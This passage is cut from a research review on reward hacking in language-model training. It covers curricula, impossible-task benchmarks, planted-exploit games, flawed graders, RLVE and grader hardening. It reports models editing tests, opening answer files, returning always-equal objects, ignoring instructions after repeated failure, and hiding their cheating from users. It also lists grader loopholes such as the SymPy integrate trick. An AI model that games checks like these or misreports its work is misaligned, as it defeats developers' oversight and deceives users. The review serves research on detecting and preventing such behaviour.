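Suppose the model solves half its problems 60 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. If the problems come in random order, about 35 per cent of honest attempts succeed in a typical batch. If the easy problems come first, 60 per cent succeed in the first half of training and 10 per cent in the second, apart from any improvement along the way. The overall average is the same, but an exploit that passes 30 per cent of the time would succeed less often than honest attempts throughout the random order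 and more often than them in the second half of the easy-first order. Wong and colleagues shuffled their easy set, so it supplied honest successes throughout training.

The proposed remedy is closer to the shuffled easy set than to the easy-first order, because it is meant to keep honest success common at every stage. It usually does this by adapting difficulty during training, which neither study tested. Wong and colleagues used fixed sets, and Deng and colleagues chose each order before training began. A schedule fixed in advance moves on to hard problems whether or not the model is ready. An adaptive controller would wait until the model was ready, unless exploits inflated the pass rate it uses. In that case, its schedule could closely resemble the easy-first order.

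*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) offers some guidance on how such a controller should work, although its results concern performance rather than hacking. Problem difficulty changed as the model learned, which favours measuring it again during training. Across three random seeds, moving from medium problems to moderately harder ones improved the final result, but then moving to even harder ones consistently reduced it. A controller that keeps raising the difficulty could therefore harm performance as well as make honest successes rarer.

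### Delay or prevention

To test whether easier problems prevent hacking or only postpone it until after the experiment ends, Wong and colleagues continued all ten easy-set runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking and performance barely changed, which suggests that the four runs without hacking had settled into honest behaviour. However, the training used a cosine schedule, which normally brings the learning rate close to zero by the planned final step. If the extra steps continued at that low rate, the model would have had little opportunity to change.

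Other studies mostly show a delay in reward hacking. Hacking took over in every condition of Prime Intellect's difficulty experiment, and the curricula that Deng and colleagues selected were better because hacking began later. Phi-4-mini trained on Wu and Tang's easier problems without hacking, but only for 200 steps.

A longer delay can still be valuable. If a developer plans to stop after 300 steps, moving the onset from step 200 to step 400 keeps hacking from dominating the run. A developer with no fixed stopping point also gets more training before hacking sets in, but has to notice the onset to know when to stop. This is easy when the exploit always involves a function named `run_tests()` and harder when nobody knows what the exploit looks like.

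Training length matters in other settings too. *ProRetrieval* (2026) trained models to write small programs that search through data. On shopping data, a model trained with ordinary GRPO peaked at step 300, began to get worse after step 550 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, as it found degenerate programs that exploited the reward. A run stopped at step 500 would not have shown this decline. The same model remained stable when trained with DAPO, which includes dynamic sampling. DAPO also changes the limits on the size of updates, so the improvement can't be attributed to dynamic sampling alone. On email data, training remained stable with both methods.

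### From planted loopholes to large training runs

A flawed grader does not always lead to hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on an arithmetic game in which the model could also edit the program that checked its answer. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game and hardly cheated.

The researchers then took models that had resisted hacking and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 per cent contained cheating. Several then learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked on more than 96 per cent of problems. Some models turned to hacking when their honest performance levelled off, which fits the worry about saturation. Others stopped producing correct solutions that they were already able to produce, which a shortage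 of solvable tasks does not explain. Khalifa and colleagues did not vary difficulty, but their results show that a model's earlier training can strongly affect whether it hacks.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also found hacking hard to produce. For its report *Investigating reward hacking*, it built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and Qwen3 models were harder to push into hacking than expected. The group suspects that these models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. Yet a Qwen3 model hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard problems, where a single exploit worked on every problem. The setups differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the theory that a reusable exploit spreads more easily than many separate ones. It also means that a run without hacking is weak evidence that a curriculum reduces hacking, unless the model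 hacks in a comparable run without that curriculum.

The two main studies are only partly independent, because they share a model, a loophole, a source of problems and most of their training settings. Both also make the exploit unusually easy to find, because every prompt names the function to overwrite. Wong and colleagues caution that hacks in real training are likely to be more varied and harder to identify.

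Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends further. SimHack made useful predictions for a model about seven times larger than the one it learned from, although both belonged to the same family. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models that have finished training also hack more on harder games.

Large runs may still behave differently, because they give a model many more chances to find a rare exploit. Suppose an exploit appears once in 100,000 rollouts. A 400-step run like those of Wong and colleagues produces 102,400 rollouts, so about 36 per cent of such runs would never encounter it. At the batch size used in *DAPO*, 8,192 rollouts per round, it would appear about once every 12 rounds, or about 80 times in 1,000 rounds. Each appearance would have less influence on the training update in the larger batch, but the model would almost certainly find the exploit. A curriculum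 for a large run would therefore have to keep the model favouring honest solutions even after it had found the exploit.

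## Tests on finished models: harder and impossible tasks

The experiments described so far changed the training tasks and recorded when hacking began. Other researchers change only the tasks they give a finished model. This costs far less than a training run, so they can include the largest commercial models. Their tests show whether a model turns to exploits when honest success becomes unlikely, but not whether more solvable tasks in training would have made it less inclined to do so.

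### Games with planted exploits

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses TextArena, an open collection of text-based games. The researchers put each game inside a software wrapper that passes on the model's moves and gives it a simulated filesystem, which it can browse without using game turns. They plant exploits among the files, and the wrapper records when the model uses one, so nobody has to judge the transcripts afterwards.

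The single-player games have two kinds of exploit. A hidden solution is a file containing the answer, such as the secret word in Wordle, and opening it counts as a hack. A logical bug is a flaw in the game's source code, which the model can read. In Wordle, for example, the bug fills out any guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, it lets the player put a large disk on a smaller one, and in the 15-Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, it lets the player swap any two neighbouring tiles.

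For these three games, the researchers defined five levels of difficulty.

| Game | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

The steps are large. The shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven.

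Five models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5-Codex) each played every game ten times at every level, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. With only ten games per combination, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for a model that hacks half the time, so the repeated rise across models and games is stronger evidence than any single increase between levels. Longer games might also give a model more time to come across the files, but that can't explain an increase in Wordle, where the harder games are shorter.

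The prompt tells the model about the filesystem and doesn't forbid opening files, so some of the recorded hacks may have come from curiosity. Every model hacked less when the researchers explicitly banned it, but some hacking continued. Threatening to replace the model if it lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under stronger threats.

Models also hacked less when hacking took more effort. In a separate Wordle test, the researchers hid the answer file deeper in the filesystem and finally encrypted it, and the hack rate fell at each step. Qwen and Kimi always opened the file when the prompt gave its location and never otherwise. These models therefore respond to the difficulty of both the honest route and the exploit. In the shared-habit calculation, the same comparison determines whether exploiting spreads.

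Three of the models each played 20 runs of ten Wordle games and remembered the earlier games in each run. The first hack often came only after several games, but from then on the models hacked almost every time. The researchers call this addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the model has learned where the answer is and can look there again with almost no effort. Its weights do not change, so this differs from an exploit spreading during training.

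### Coding tasks with the answers within reach

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the same method to 89 realistic coding and system-administration tasks. They left each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called admin and recorded whether the agent opened either. A note in the folder describes the files as material for validating the benchmark.

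The researchers grouped the tasks by how long models took on average to solve them honestly. Forty tasks took up to 5 minutes and 27 took between 5 and 15 minutes. The remaining 22 took longer, or no model solved them. When the prompt warned against unintended shortcuts without naming the folder, agents tended to hack more on the harder tasks.

In these runs, Kimi K3 hacked 12% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 16%, Claude Opus 5 17%, GLM-5.2 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%. Gemini accounted for 52 of the 113 runs with a hack, so the trend across all models depends heavily on that one model. Solving time is a rough measure of difficulty, since compiling a large program can be slow without being hard. A long run also gives an agent more chances to open the folder.

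The wording of the prompt affected hacking more than the choice of model did for every agent except Gemini. With no warning, the five agents hacked between 23 and 48 per cent of tasks. When the prompt told them not to read the folder, three never did, GLM-5.2 did in 4.5 per cent of runs and Gemini did in 16 per cent.

*Coding or Cheating?* tested whether agents look for an answer that isn't there. It gave nine models repair tasks from three large codebases, including the Linux kernel, after removing every trace of the published fix and blocking internet access. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway. These searches were rare on the easier tasks, and more models tried them on the harder ones. All 20 tasks came from a pool selected for difficulty, so "easier" is relative.

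Cheating started at different points in the two experiments. In *Coding or Cheating?*, models typically tried to solve the problem first and began searching when they got stuck. In Terminal Bench, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, before most agents could have failed many times. Some of these agents may have looked around and used the files they found. If so, making the tasks easier would do less to stop them than moving those files.

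### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes existing coding tasks impossible by changing their tests to contradict the written specification. A solution can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate shows how often a model cheats.

The change took two forms. For example, a function that counts the days between two dates should return 60 for 1 January to 1 March 2024. A "one-off" change makes the test expect 61 instead, and a model can pass by adding a special case for that pair of dates. A "conflicting" change keeps the test that expects 60 and adds another that expects 61, so no ordinary function can pass both. Models in the experiment still found ways to pass. Some edited the tests, some counted how often the tests had called the function and changed the answer accordingly, and some returned an object that compared as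 equal to anything.

The researchers applied both changes to 103 programming-contest problems and to 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. They told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off repair tasks but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off contest problems.

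Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of this pattern may reflect ability, because to pass, a model usually has to satisfy all the unaltered tests as well. A model that tries to cheat but fails those tests counts as honest.

Ability may also explain a result that seems to contradict the others. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on ImpossibleBench when the original version of the task was easier. They suggest that on a hard task, even cheating requires time to understand the code. No ImpossibleBench task can be solved honestly, so a harder original only makes cheating harder. Difficulty seems to increase hacking when cheating stays easy, as in the games and Terminal Bench, where opening an answer file takes about the same effort at every level while solving the task honestly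 gets harder.

The exact rates are uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own changes broke the test file in 54 of 348 one-off repair tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, for example by leaving code that would not compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that each altered test failed both with the correct fix and with no fix, but a broken file also fails both times. On about one task in six, a model that repaired the file and then passed could therefore be counted as cheating.

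### Results on 2026 models

Among the newest models, cheating rates on impossible tasks range from zero to 100 per cent. Roth and colleagues ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and each cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four, although it had hacked Terminal Bench the most. A single test is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendency to cheat.

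In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 short Python tasks, such as recognising palindromes, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts. The last column gives the share of cheats in which the model clearly explained the conflict to the user in its final report.

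| Model | Cheated | Cheats clearly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | None to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | None to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

In 97 per cent of the cheats, the model's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification. But the instructions were ambiguous about which mattered more. Ozer and Nti then added guidance that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, and none of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed. Much of the original cheating may therefore have been a choice between two conflicting instructions, which is a milder problem than ignoring a clear one. Some models also hid this choice from the user, which is harder to excuse.

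Anthropic runs its own tests of this kind. Claude Mythos Preview had a hack rate of 37.5 per cent on impossible coding problems, or 20 per cent with a prompt that discourages hacking, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the model's *System Card* (2026). The notes give 45 and 37.5 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to allthings.how, Claude Opus 4.7 also cheated 45 per cent of the time by default, but only 12.5 per cent with the prompt. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the gap between 45 and 37.5 per cent would be three attempts.

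Anthropic also tested impossible tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface. With the discouraging prompt, Mythos Preview's hack rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24 to 31.6 per cent. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the new model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from outside testers (Ozer and Nti; Roth and colleagues).

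Claude Opus 5 cheated on most of ImpossibleBench, but the zeros for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came from different tasks and prompts, so they don't establish that training improved. Comparing finished models also can't show which part of their training made the difference.

### What happens inside the model before a hack

Repeated failure seems to be part of what leads models to cheat. In an exploratory analysis, Ozer and Nti found that telling models they had already failed and drawn criticism raised cheating from 68 to 86 per cent among GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek. A threat of shutdown had no effect. Their preregistered test, which combined both kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

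In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of failure in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in any of them. They subtracted the average activations for stories where the task went well from those for stories where it went badly, which gave a direction they call task badness. They could then measure how far a model's activations pointed in this direction while it worked on something else.

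On ImpossibleBench, the signal in Qwen3.6-27B rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the activations' overall size during the ten turns before a hack, but by only 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. After the hack, it fell almost to the level of runs on solvable tasks. No threshold separated runs with cheating from runs without it, since most runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs had cheated.

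The researchers also changed the signal directly. On a task where Qwen normally cheated 97 per cent of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut this to 39 per cent. The model still identified the tests as impossible, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but only because the model could no longer detect failure. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent.

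The other two models fit this pattern less well. Gemma-4-31B showed the rise on ImpossibleBench but not on a set of business tasks, where it usually cheated after at most one rejection. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in all failing runs, whether or not the model cheated. The causal evidence therefore comes from one model and a few tasks.

Even so, it suggests that failure itself might prompt a model to try an exploit. The toy calculations left this out by treating a model's tendency to try exploits as independent of task difficulty. If failure does have this effect, solvable tasks would help honest solutions compete with exploits during training, and the model would also produce fewer exploits for the updates to reinforce.

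This may not make a lasting difference. A model trained only on tasks it can often solve might hack less because it rarely gets stuck, but hack just as readily when it does. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model with the same loopholes but different supplies of solvable tasks, then giving both the same impossible tasks. Wong and colleagues closed the loophole in their final test, so it measured their models' ability rather than their tendency to cheat.

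### Learning to report failure

Training only on solvable tasks could even make this worse. A model should tell the user when a task can't be done, but it may never learn to do so if every task it sees in training is solvable.

Adding unsolvable tasks would not help unless the developer also rewards reports that a task is impossible. An ordinary grader gives such a report 0, like any other failure. If every rollout in a group fails, the group has no effect on training, and if one passes by using an exploit, the update makes any honest reports in the group less likely.

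Most of the evidence that models can report failure comes from prompting rather than training. Zhong and colleagues gave models a phrase they could submit to stop work and ask for human help. Cheating on the conflicting repair tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Together with Ozer and Nti's results from adding guidance, this suggests that many models can already report a conflict but don't do so without clear permission.

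Training could in principle make this the default. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a rule that a grader could use: if the tests contradict each other or the specification, implement the specification faithfully and report the conflict. ImpossibleBench's method would supply the tasks. Any pass on an impossible task is a cheat, so the grader can give it 0 without an audit.

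Suppose that 30 per cent of training tasks are impossible in this way and that correctly reporting one earns a reward of 1. An exploit that passes every test then earns 0.7 on average. A model that reports the impossible tasks and honestly solves a share s of the others earns 0.3 + 0.7s, which is more than 0.7 once s exceeds 57 per cent. A supply of solvable tasks would help keep s above that threshold. With ordinary tasks alone, honest work could at best match the exploit, which would earn 1.

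This calculation has two weak points. A model could learn to report the impossible tasks and exploit all the rest, which would earn the full reward of 1. The models in Ozer and Nti's tests usually recognised the contradiction, so they could probably tell the two kinds of task apart. A model that can't tell them apart might learn to give up too early. Reporting every task as impossible would earn 0.3, which is more than honest attempts earn if the model solves fewer than 43 per cent of the solvable tasks. Cutting the share of impossible tasks to 10 per cent would lower that threshold to 11 per cent, but tasks that the model solves once in 64 tries would still fall below it.

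## Training on procedurally generated environments

Zeng and colleagues tested procedural generation using RLVE (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments). They call their collection of 400 hand-built environments RLVE-Gym.

### How RLVE sets the difficulty

Each RLVE environment has an input template, a problem generator and a grader. In the sorting environment, the template is an instruction to put a list of numbers in ascending order. The generator program fills in the list, and the grader program sorts the same list and compares the result with the model's answer. The generator also takes a difficulty level d, a whole number from 0 upwards, and makes the list roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers long, which is 3 numbers at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20.

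An RLVE environment is a family of tasks that share a grader. In each task, the model's only action is to write an answer.

The difficulty rule runs separately in each environment. With the default settings and 16 rollouts per problem, it works like this:

1. Training starts with level 0 as both the lowest and the highest level in use.
2. For each new problem, the system picks a level at random from the current range.
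3. The system counts correct answers at the highest level only. Once it has at least 128 rollouts there, it calculates the accuracy.
4. If the accuracy is 90 per cent or more, the highest level goes up by one. The count then starts again, whether or not the level changed.
5. If the range now covers more than four levels, the lowest level goes up too.

Suppose the model has just passed level 7 in sorting. New lists now come from levels 5 to 8, and the model has already reached 90 per cent accuracy on three of these four levels. It can therefore usually solve most of the problems it sees, which are much easier than the tasks 1a3orn prefers. The model still learns from them, because at a 90 per cent pass rate about four in five groups of 16 rollouts give a training signal.

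The rule never lowers the difficulty, so a model that gets worse at sorting still receives the longer lists. An exploit that inflated the measured accuracy would also move the model to longer lists too soon, as in the earlier calculation.

The size of a difficulty step differs between environments. Going up one level makes a sorting list about 10 per cent longer, but it raises the largest possible Sudoku grid from 4×4 to 9×9, and the next level raises it to 16×16. A model could find one Sudoku level easy and be unable to solve much of the next, with no level in between for the rule to select.

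### Adaptive and fixed difficulty

To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting alone, once with adaptive difficulty and three times with levels drawn from a fixed range. They did the same with multiplication. Training on only levels 0 and 1 led to the saturation mentioned earlier, with the share of informative prompts falling to zero.

With levels 0 to 100, the share stayed above zero but well below that of the adaptive run. Many of these problems were impossible because the model could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer, while a list at level 100 has about 41,000 numbers by the length formula.

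The third range, levels 0 to 20, had an unfair advantage because the main test problems came from the same levels. Adaptive training still matched or outperformed it on those problems and kept the highest share of informative prompts.

A developer could find a good fixed range for one kind of problem by trial and error, but not easily for hundreds. After 400 steps of adaptive training on 256 environments, the highest levels that four models had reached ranged from 0 to 12. The researchers then trained the same models with levels 0 to 20 in every environment, and all four did worse. In an environment where the adaptive run had reached only level 2, the fixed range of 21 levels included 18 that were harder than any used in that run.

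### More kinds of problem

The researchers also varied the number of environments. They trained the four models on multiplication alone, then on 4, 16 and 256 environments, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments kept out of training. Every model's accuracy rose with the number of training environments. Since a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the gain came from the variety of problems rather than their number.

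Some of the 50 test environments closely resemble environments in the training set. For example, the 256 training environments include one version of the Skyscraper logic puzzle, and the test set includes another. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice on similar problems.

Papers also differ somewhat on what counts as a new environment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong et al., 2026) uses "environment scaling" only for changes to the rules of interaction, such as the actions open to the model or how its surroundings respond. It calls new goals under the same rules "task scaling". By that definition, RLVE mostly adds tasks, because the model always reads a prompt and writes an answer. RLVE's results may not carry over to agents that must learn new tools or software.

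### Training a saturated model further

The main experiment started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small reasoning model whose performance had levelled off. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49 points. A different team ran the continued training, so the environments may not account for the whole difference.

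A second comparison used the same setup to train OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning, on either RLVE or DeepMath-103K. DeepMath-103K is a set of 103,000 mathematics problems that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. The model scored about two points higher on average after training with RLVE.

These results show that procedural generation can postpone saturation, but Zeng and colleagues did not measure reward hacking in any of their runs, so the results don't establish whether it also reduces hacking. The benchmark scores give some indirect reassurance, since an exploit that works only on RLVE's graders would not raise them. The model could still have exploited a few of the 400 graders while learning from the rest as intended.

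### When checking is easier than solving

RLVE leaves less room for hacking than the coding experiments did. The model can only write text, so it cannot rewrite the tests or open a file with the answers. RLVE also generates each problem fresh, so a hard-coded answer like the one in the date example would soon fail.

The grader also has an advantage over the model because it can run code. Many of the environments come from programming contests, where competitors write a program that solves the problem. In RLVE, the model has to work out such a program's output by reasoning, while the grader runs one.

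In some environments the grader can check an answer without solving the problem. The Sudoku generator starts from a completed grid, rearranges it in ways that keep it valid, and blanks out some cells. The grader checks the answer against the rules, which is quick however hard the puzzle is, and it can accept any valid solution if there are several.

Integration works in a similar way. The generator makes up a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative. The model has to find a function with that derivative, and the grader differentiates the answer to check it. Differentiation is mechanical, but even specialised software sometimes fails to integrate a function. Tasks like these could remain checkable when they are too hard for people to solve.

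An easy check can still be incomplete. A Sudoku grader has to confirm that the model kept the digits already printed in the puzzle. If it checked only the rows, columns and boxes, one memorised grid would pass every puzzle of the same size. Solvable tasks can slow this kind of reusable exploit but not reverse it.

The integration environment carries a different risk. It asks for answers in the notation of SymPy, a Python mathematics library that includes a command for integrating a function. Unless the grader rejects this command, the model could submit the command applied to the function in the question, leaving the grader to compute the integral.

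Partial credit can also lead to reward hacking. In one environment, the model has to count the permutations that meet certain conditions. The reward is the smaller of the model's answer and the correct count divided by the larger, raised to the tenth power, so an answer of 95 earns about 0.60 when the correct count is 100. If none of the 16 rollouts gives the correct count, GRPO reinforces the closest answers, and the model may learn to estimate instead of counting.

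The grader loses some of its advantage when the model has tools. An agent that can run code can sort a list or solve a Sudoku with a short program, so these tasks no longer teach it to reason. An agent that shares a computer with the grader may also be able to interfere with the check.

Some agent tasks are still much easier to check than to solve. *MiMo-V2.6* describes cybersecurity tasks in which the agent must reproduce a known bug by finding an input that crashes a program. The grader compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, although finding the input can be very difficult.

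Creative writing and open-ended research have no such check. Zeng and colleagues leave these tasks to future work and note that the difficulty of the tasks is also hard to control.

### Environments written by language models

Building 400 environments by hand took a lot of expert work, so Zeng and colleagues also tried having leading language models write them. They found it hard to maintain quality without human help and report three main problems:

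- The input templates could be ambiguous.
- The generators did not reliably and efficiently produce valid, varied problems.
- The graders could not cope with the variety of answers that models give.

The models also struggled to invent problems that are easier to check than to solve. The researchers describe these attempts as preliminary and give no failure rates.

Newer projects nevertheless use models to generate many environments, particularly for terminal tasks, where an agent operates a computer by typing commands. *SETA* (2026) builds terminal environments from sources such as public questions and answers, then adapts their difficulty and adds variety, much as RLVE does for reasoning problems. *T1* (2026) uses 15,000 generated tasks. One example is to search hundreds of versions of a program for the change that introduced a bug, fix the bug and prove that the fix works.

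*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) checked the quality of three such collections. GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, grader and setup files and assigned the task to one of eight categories. A task counted as clean if the instructions were clear, a correct solution would pass, and the grader tested whether the work was really done.

| Collection | Clean | Grader too weak | Other faults |
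|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% | 29.5% |

Weak graders were the most common fault in all three. Many checked only the format of the output, or tested a few fixed inputs whose answers a model could hard-code. Other faults included ambiguous instructions and missing files, so two of the problems Zeng and colleagues had with model-written environments appear here too. TermiGen's creators had used it to collect demonstrations rather than for reinforcement learning, where a weak grader does more damage.

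The true share of clean tasks may be even lower. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed with 94 of GPT-5.4's 105 "defective" verdicts but only 6 of its 15 "clean" ones. If those rates held across TMax, Claude Opus 4.8 would judge only about a fifth of the collection clean, although 15 tasks are too few for a firm estimate.

In the earlier example, a developer diluted 20 exploit-only tasks with 580 new ones, assuming the new graders were sound. If the new tasks had weak graders as often as those in TMax, about 234 of them could reward an exploit. The model would solve many of these honestly, so they would not all favour exploits, but the developer would have added far more flawed graders than the original set had.

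### What flawed graders reward

Yao and colleagues also looked at what agents did on faulty TMax tasks. In one task, the agent had to reconstruct a news ticker from a video, but the correct text was in a file that the agent could read. The agent first tried to extract the text from the video, but its result was only 37 per cent similar to the correct text, and it needed 85 per cent. It then copied the text from the file and received full reward.

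On another task, the agent had to write a C++ program that found the fastest route between two data centres. The program kept timing out, so the agent wrote a Python script to produce the answer, although the instructions forbade this. The grader checked that the C++ program existed and that the answer was correct, but never ran the program. In both cases the agent took a shortcut only after the intended method failed, as many of the finished models did on difficult coding tasks.

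Other graders rejected correct work. One checked for a probability of 0.664815, but the formula in the instructions gives 0.664799, and the difference was larger than the grader's tolerance. Honest work cannot pass such a task, so the task belongs with the exploit-only tasks described earlier.

Filtering out faulty tasks improved training. The researchers removed tasks that GPT-5.4 had flagged or could not solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500. An 8B model trained on these, with a small penalty for repeating commands, averaged 19.4 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 17.7 per cent after training on 3,500 random TMax tasks. Some of the difference may come from the penalty or from removing tasks that were too hard, rather than from better graders.

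One of their early experiments is more directly relevant to reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-8B on unfiltered TermiGen tasks and gave partial credit for passing some of the checks. The model's reward rose during training, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell. The transcripts suggested that it had learned to satisfy a few checks and then declare the task finished.

The researchers repeated the training with a model first trained on a larger and more varied set of demonstrations, 78,000 instead of about 13,600. This time the benchmark scores rose. They suggest that a model with the skills to solve its tasks is less likely to take shortcuts. This supports the idea behind the proposed remedy, but they made the tasks more solvable by improving the model, not by changing the tasks. They inferred hacking from benchmark scores, output length and transcripts, and did not report a hack rate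 for either run.

### Repairing graders at scale

Attacking a grader shows which faults a model can exploit, whereas reading it reveals only possible faults. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks without showing them the graders' code. The models found working exploits on 409 of them, or 22 per cent. Even in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits on 47 of 89 tasks. These figures measure how many graders models can exploit, not how often a model would cheat without being asked.

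The same researchers then automated the repairs. They first moved each grader to a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's finished work, which brings the task closer to RLVE, where the grader only reads an answer. A single model then alternated between searching for exploits and repairing the grader over several rounds. After a repair, known honest solutions still had to pass, and a fresh attempt at the task had to succeed.

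On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, this reduced Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating from 70 to 12 per cent. Its honest solve rate fell only from 93 to 91 per cent. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had played both roles, so a developer may not need its strongest model for this work. But when Opus 5 could read the repaired grader's code, it still cheated successfully in 63 per cent of attempts. A model in training would not normally see that code, though it might find some of the same weaknesses over thousands of rollouts. The researchers did not train a model on the repaired tasks, so the effect on hacking during training is unknown.

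*MiMo-V2.6* reports reward hacking during a large training run on environments of this kind. Xiaomi generated coding tasks from published bug fixes, employees' requests and existing programs, and built thousands of simulated workplaces with files and software. For coding tasks that came with a known fix, test results had to be consistent across eight repeated runs, both before and after the fix was applied.

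An agent also attempted each coding task four times, and a second agent judged whether each solution was correct, regardless of its reward. A wrong solution that passed suggested that the grader was too weak, and a correct solution that failed suggested that it was too strict. In effect, this compares the pass rate with the honest solve rate before training begins, although four attempts give only a rough estimate and the judge can make mistakes.

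Xiaomi also gets a training signal from some tasks that the model usually passes. A model grader scores the quality of each solution and the way the agent worked, and the system multiplies these scores by the test result, so rollouts that all pass can still earn different rewards. This postpones saturation without new tasks, but when every rollout passes, the signal depends entirely on the grader's scores, which may be easier to exploit than tests.

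During the final run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of rollouts for both Xiaomi models. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean up to 500 hacks per step. On most coding tasks, a grader agent looked for hacks and set their reward to zero before the system calculated advantages. Detected exploits therefore counted as failures and became less likely, which adding solvable tasks alone cannot achieve.

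The 2 per cent figure leaves out any hacks that the graders missed. The low rate shows that hacking need not take over a large run on generated tasks. It doesn't show how much the supply of solvable tasks contributed, because Xiaomi used varied tasks, repaired environments, examples of corrected hacking and zero rewards for detected hacks together. Xiaomi also compared smaller, coding-only runs with and without the grader agent. Models trained without the agent increasingly used workarounds to pass the tests, but Xiaomi gives no hack rates for this comparison.

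## Self-play training: how Absolute Zero and its successors propose tasks

Zeng and colleagues struggled to get language models to write a template, a problem generator and a grader that all worked. Self-play can require much less of the model. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes only a short Python program and an input for it. Running the program gives the correct answer, so the model never has to write a grader.

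The same model acts as both proposer and solver, and training rewards it in both roles. Nobody supplies any problems or answers.

### One program, three kinds of task

Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the proposer writes this function, with the list [3, 3, 5] as its input:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sum(set(numbers))
```

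The function removes repeated numbers and adds up the rest, so Python returns 8. Hiding one part of the triplet creates a task, so there are three kinds of task, one for each part that can be hidden.

In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. It can't run the program, so it must reason through the code. The grader compares its answer with the 8 that Python returned.

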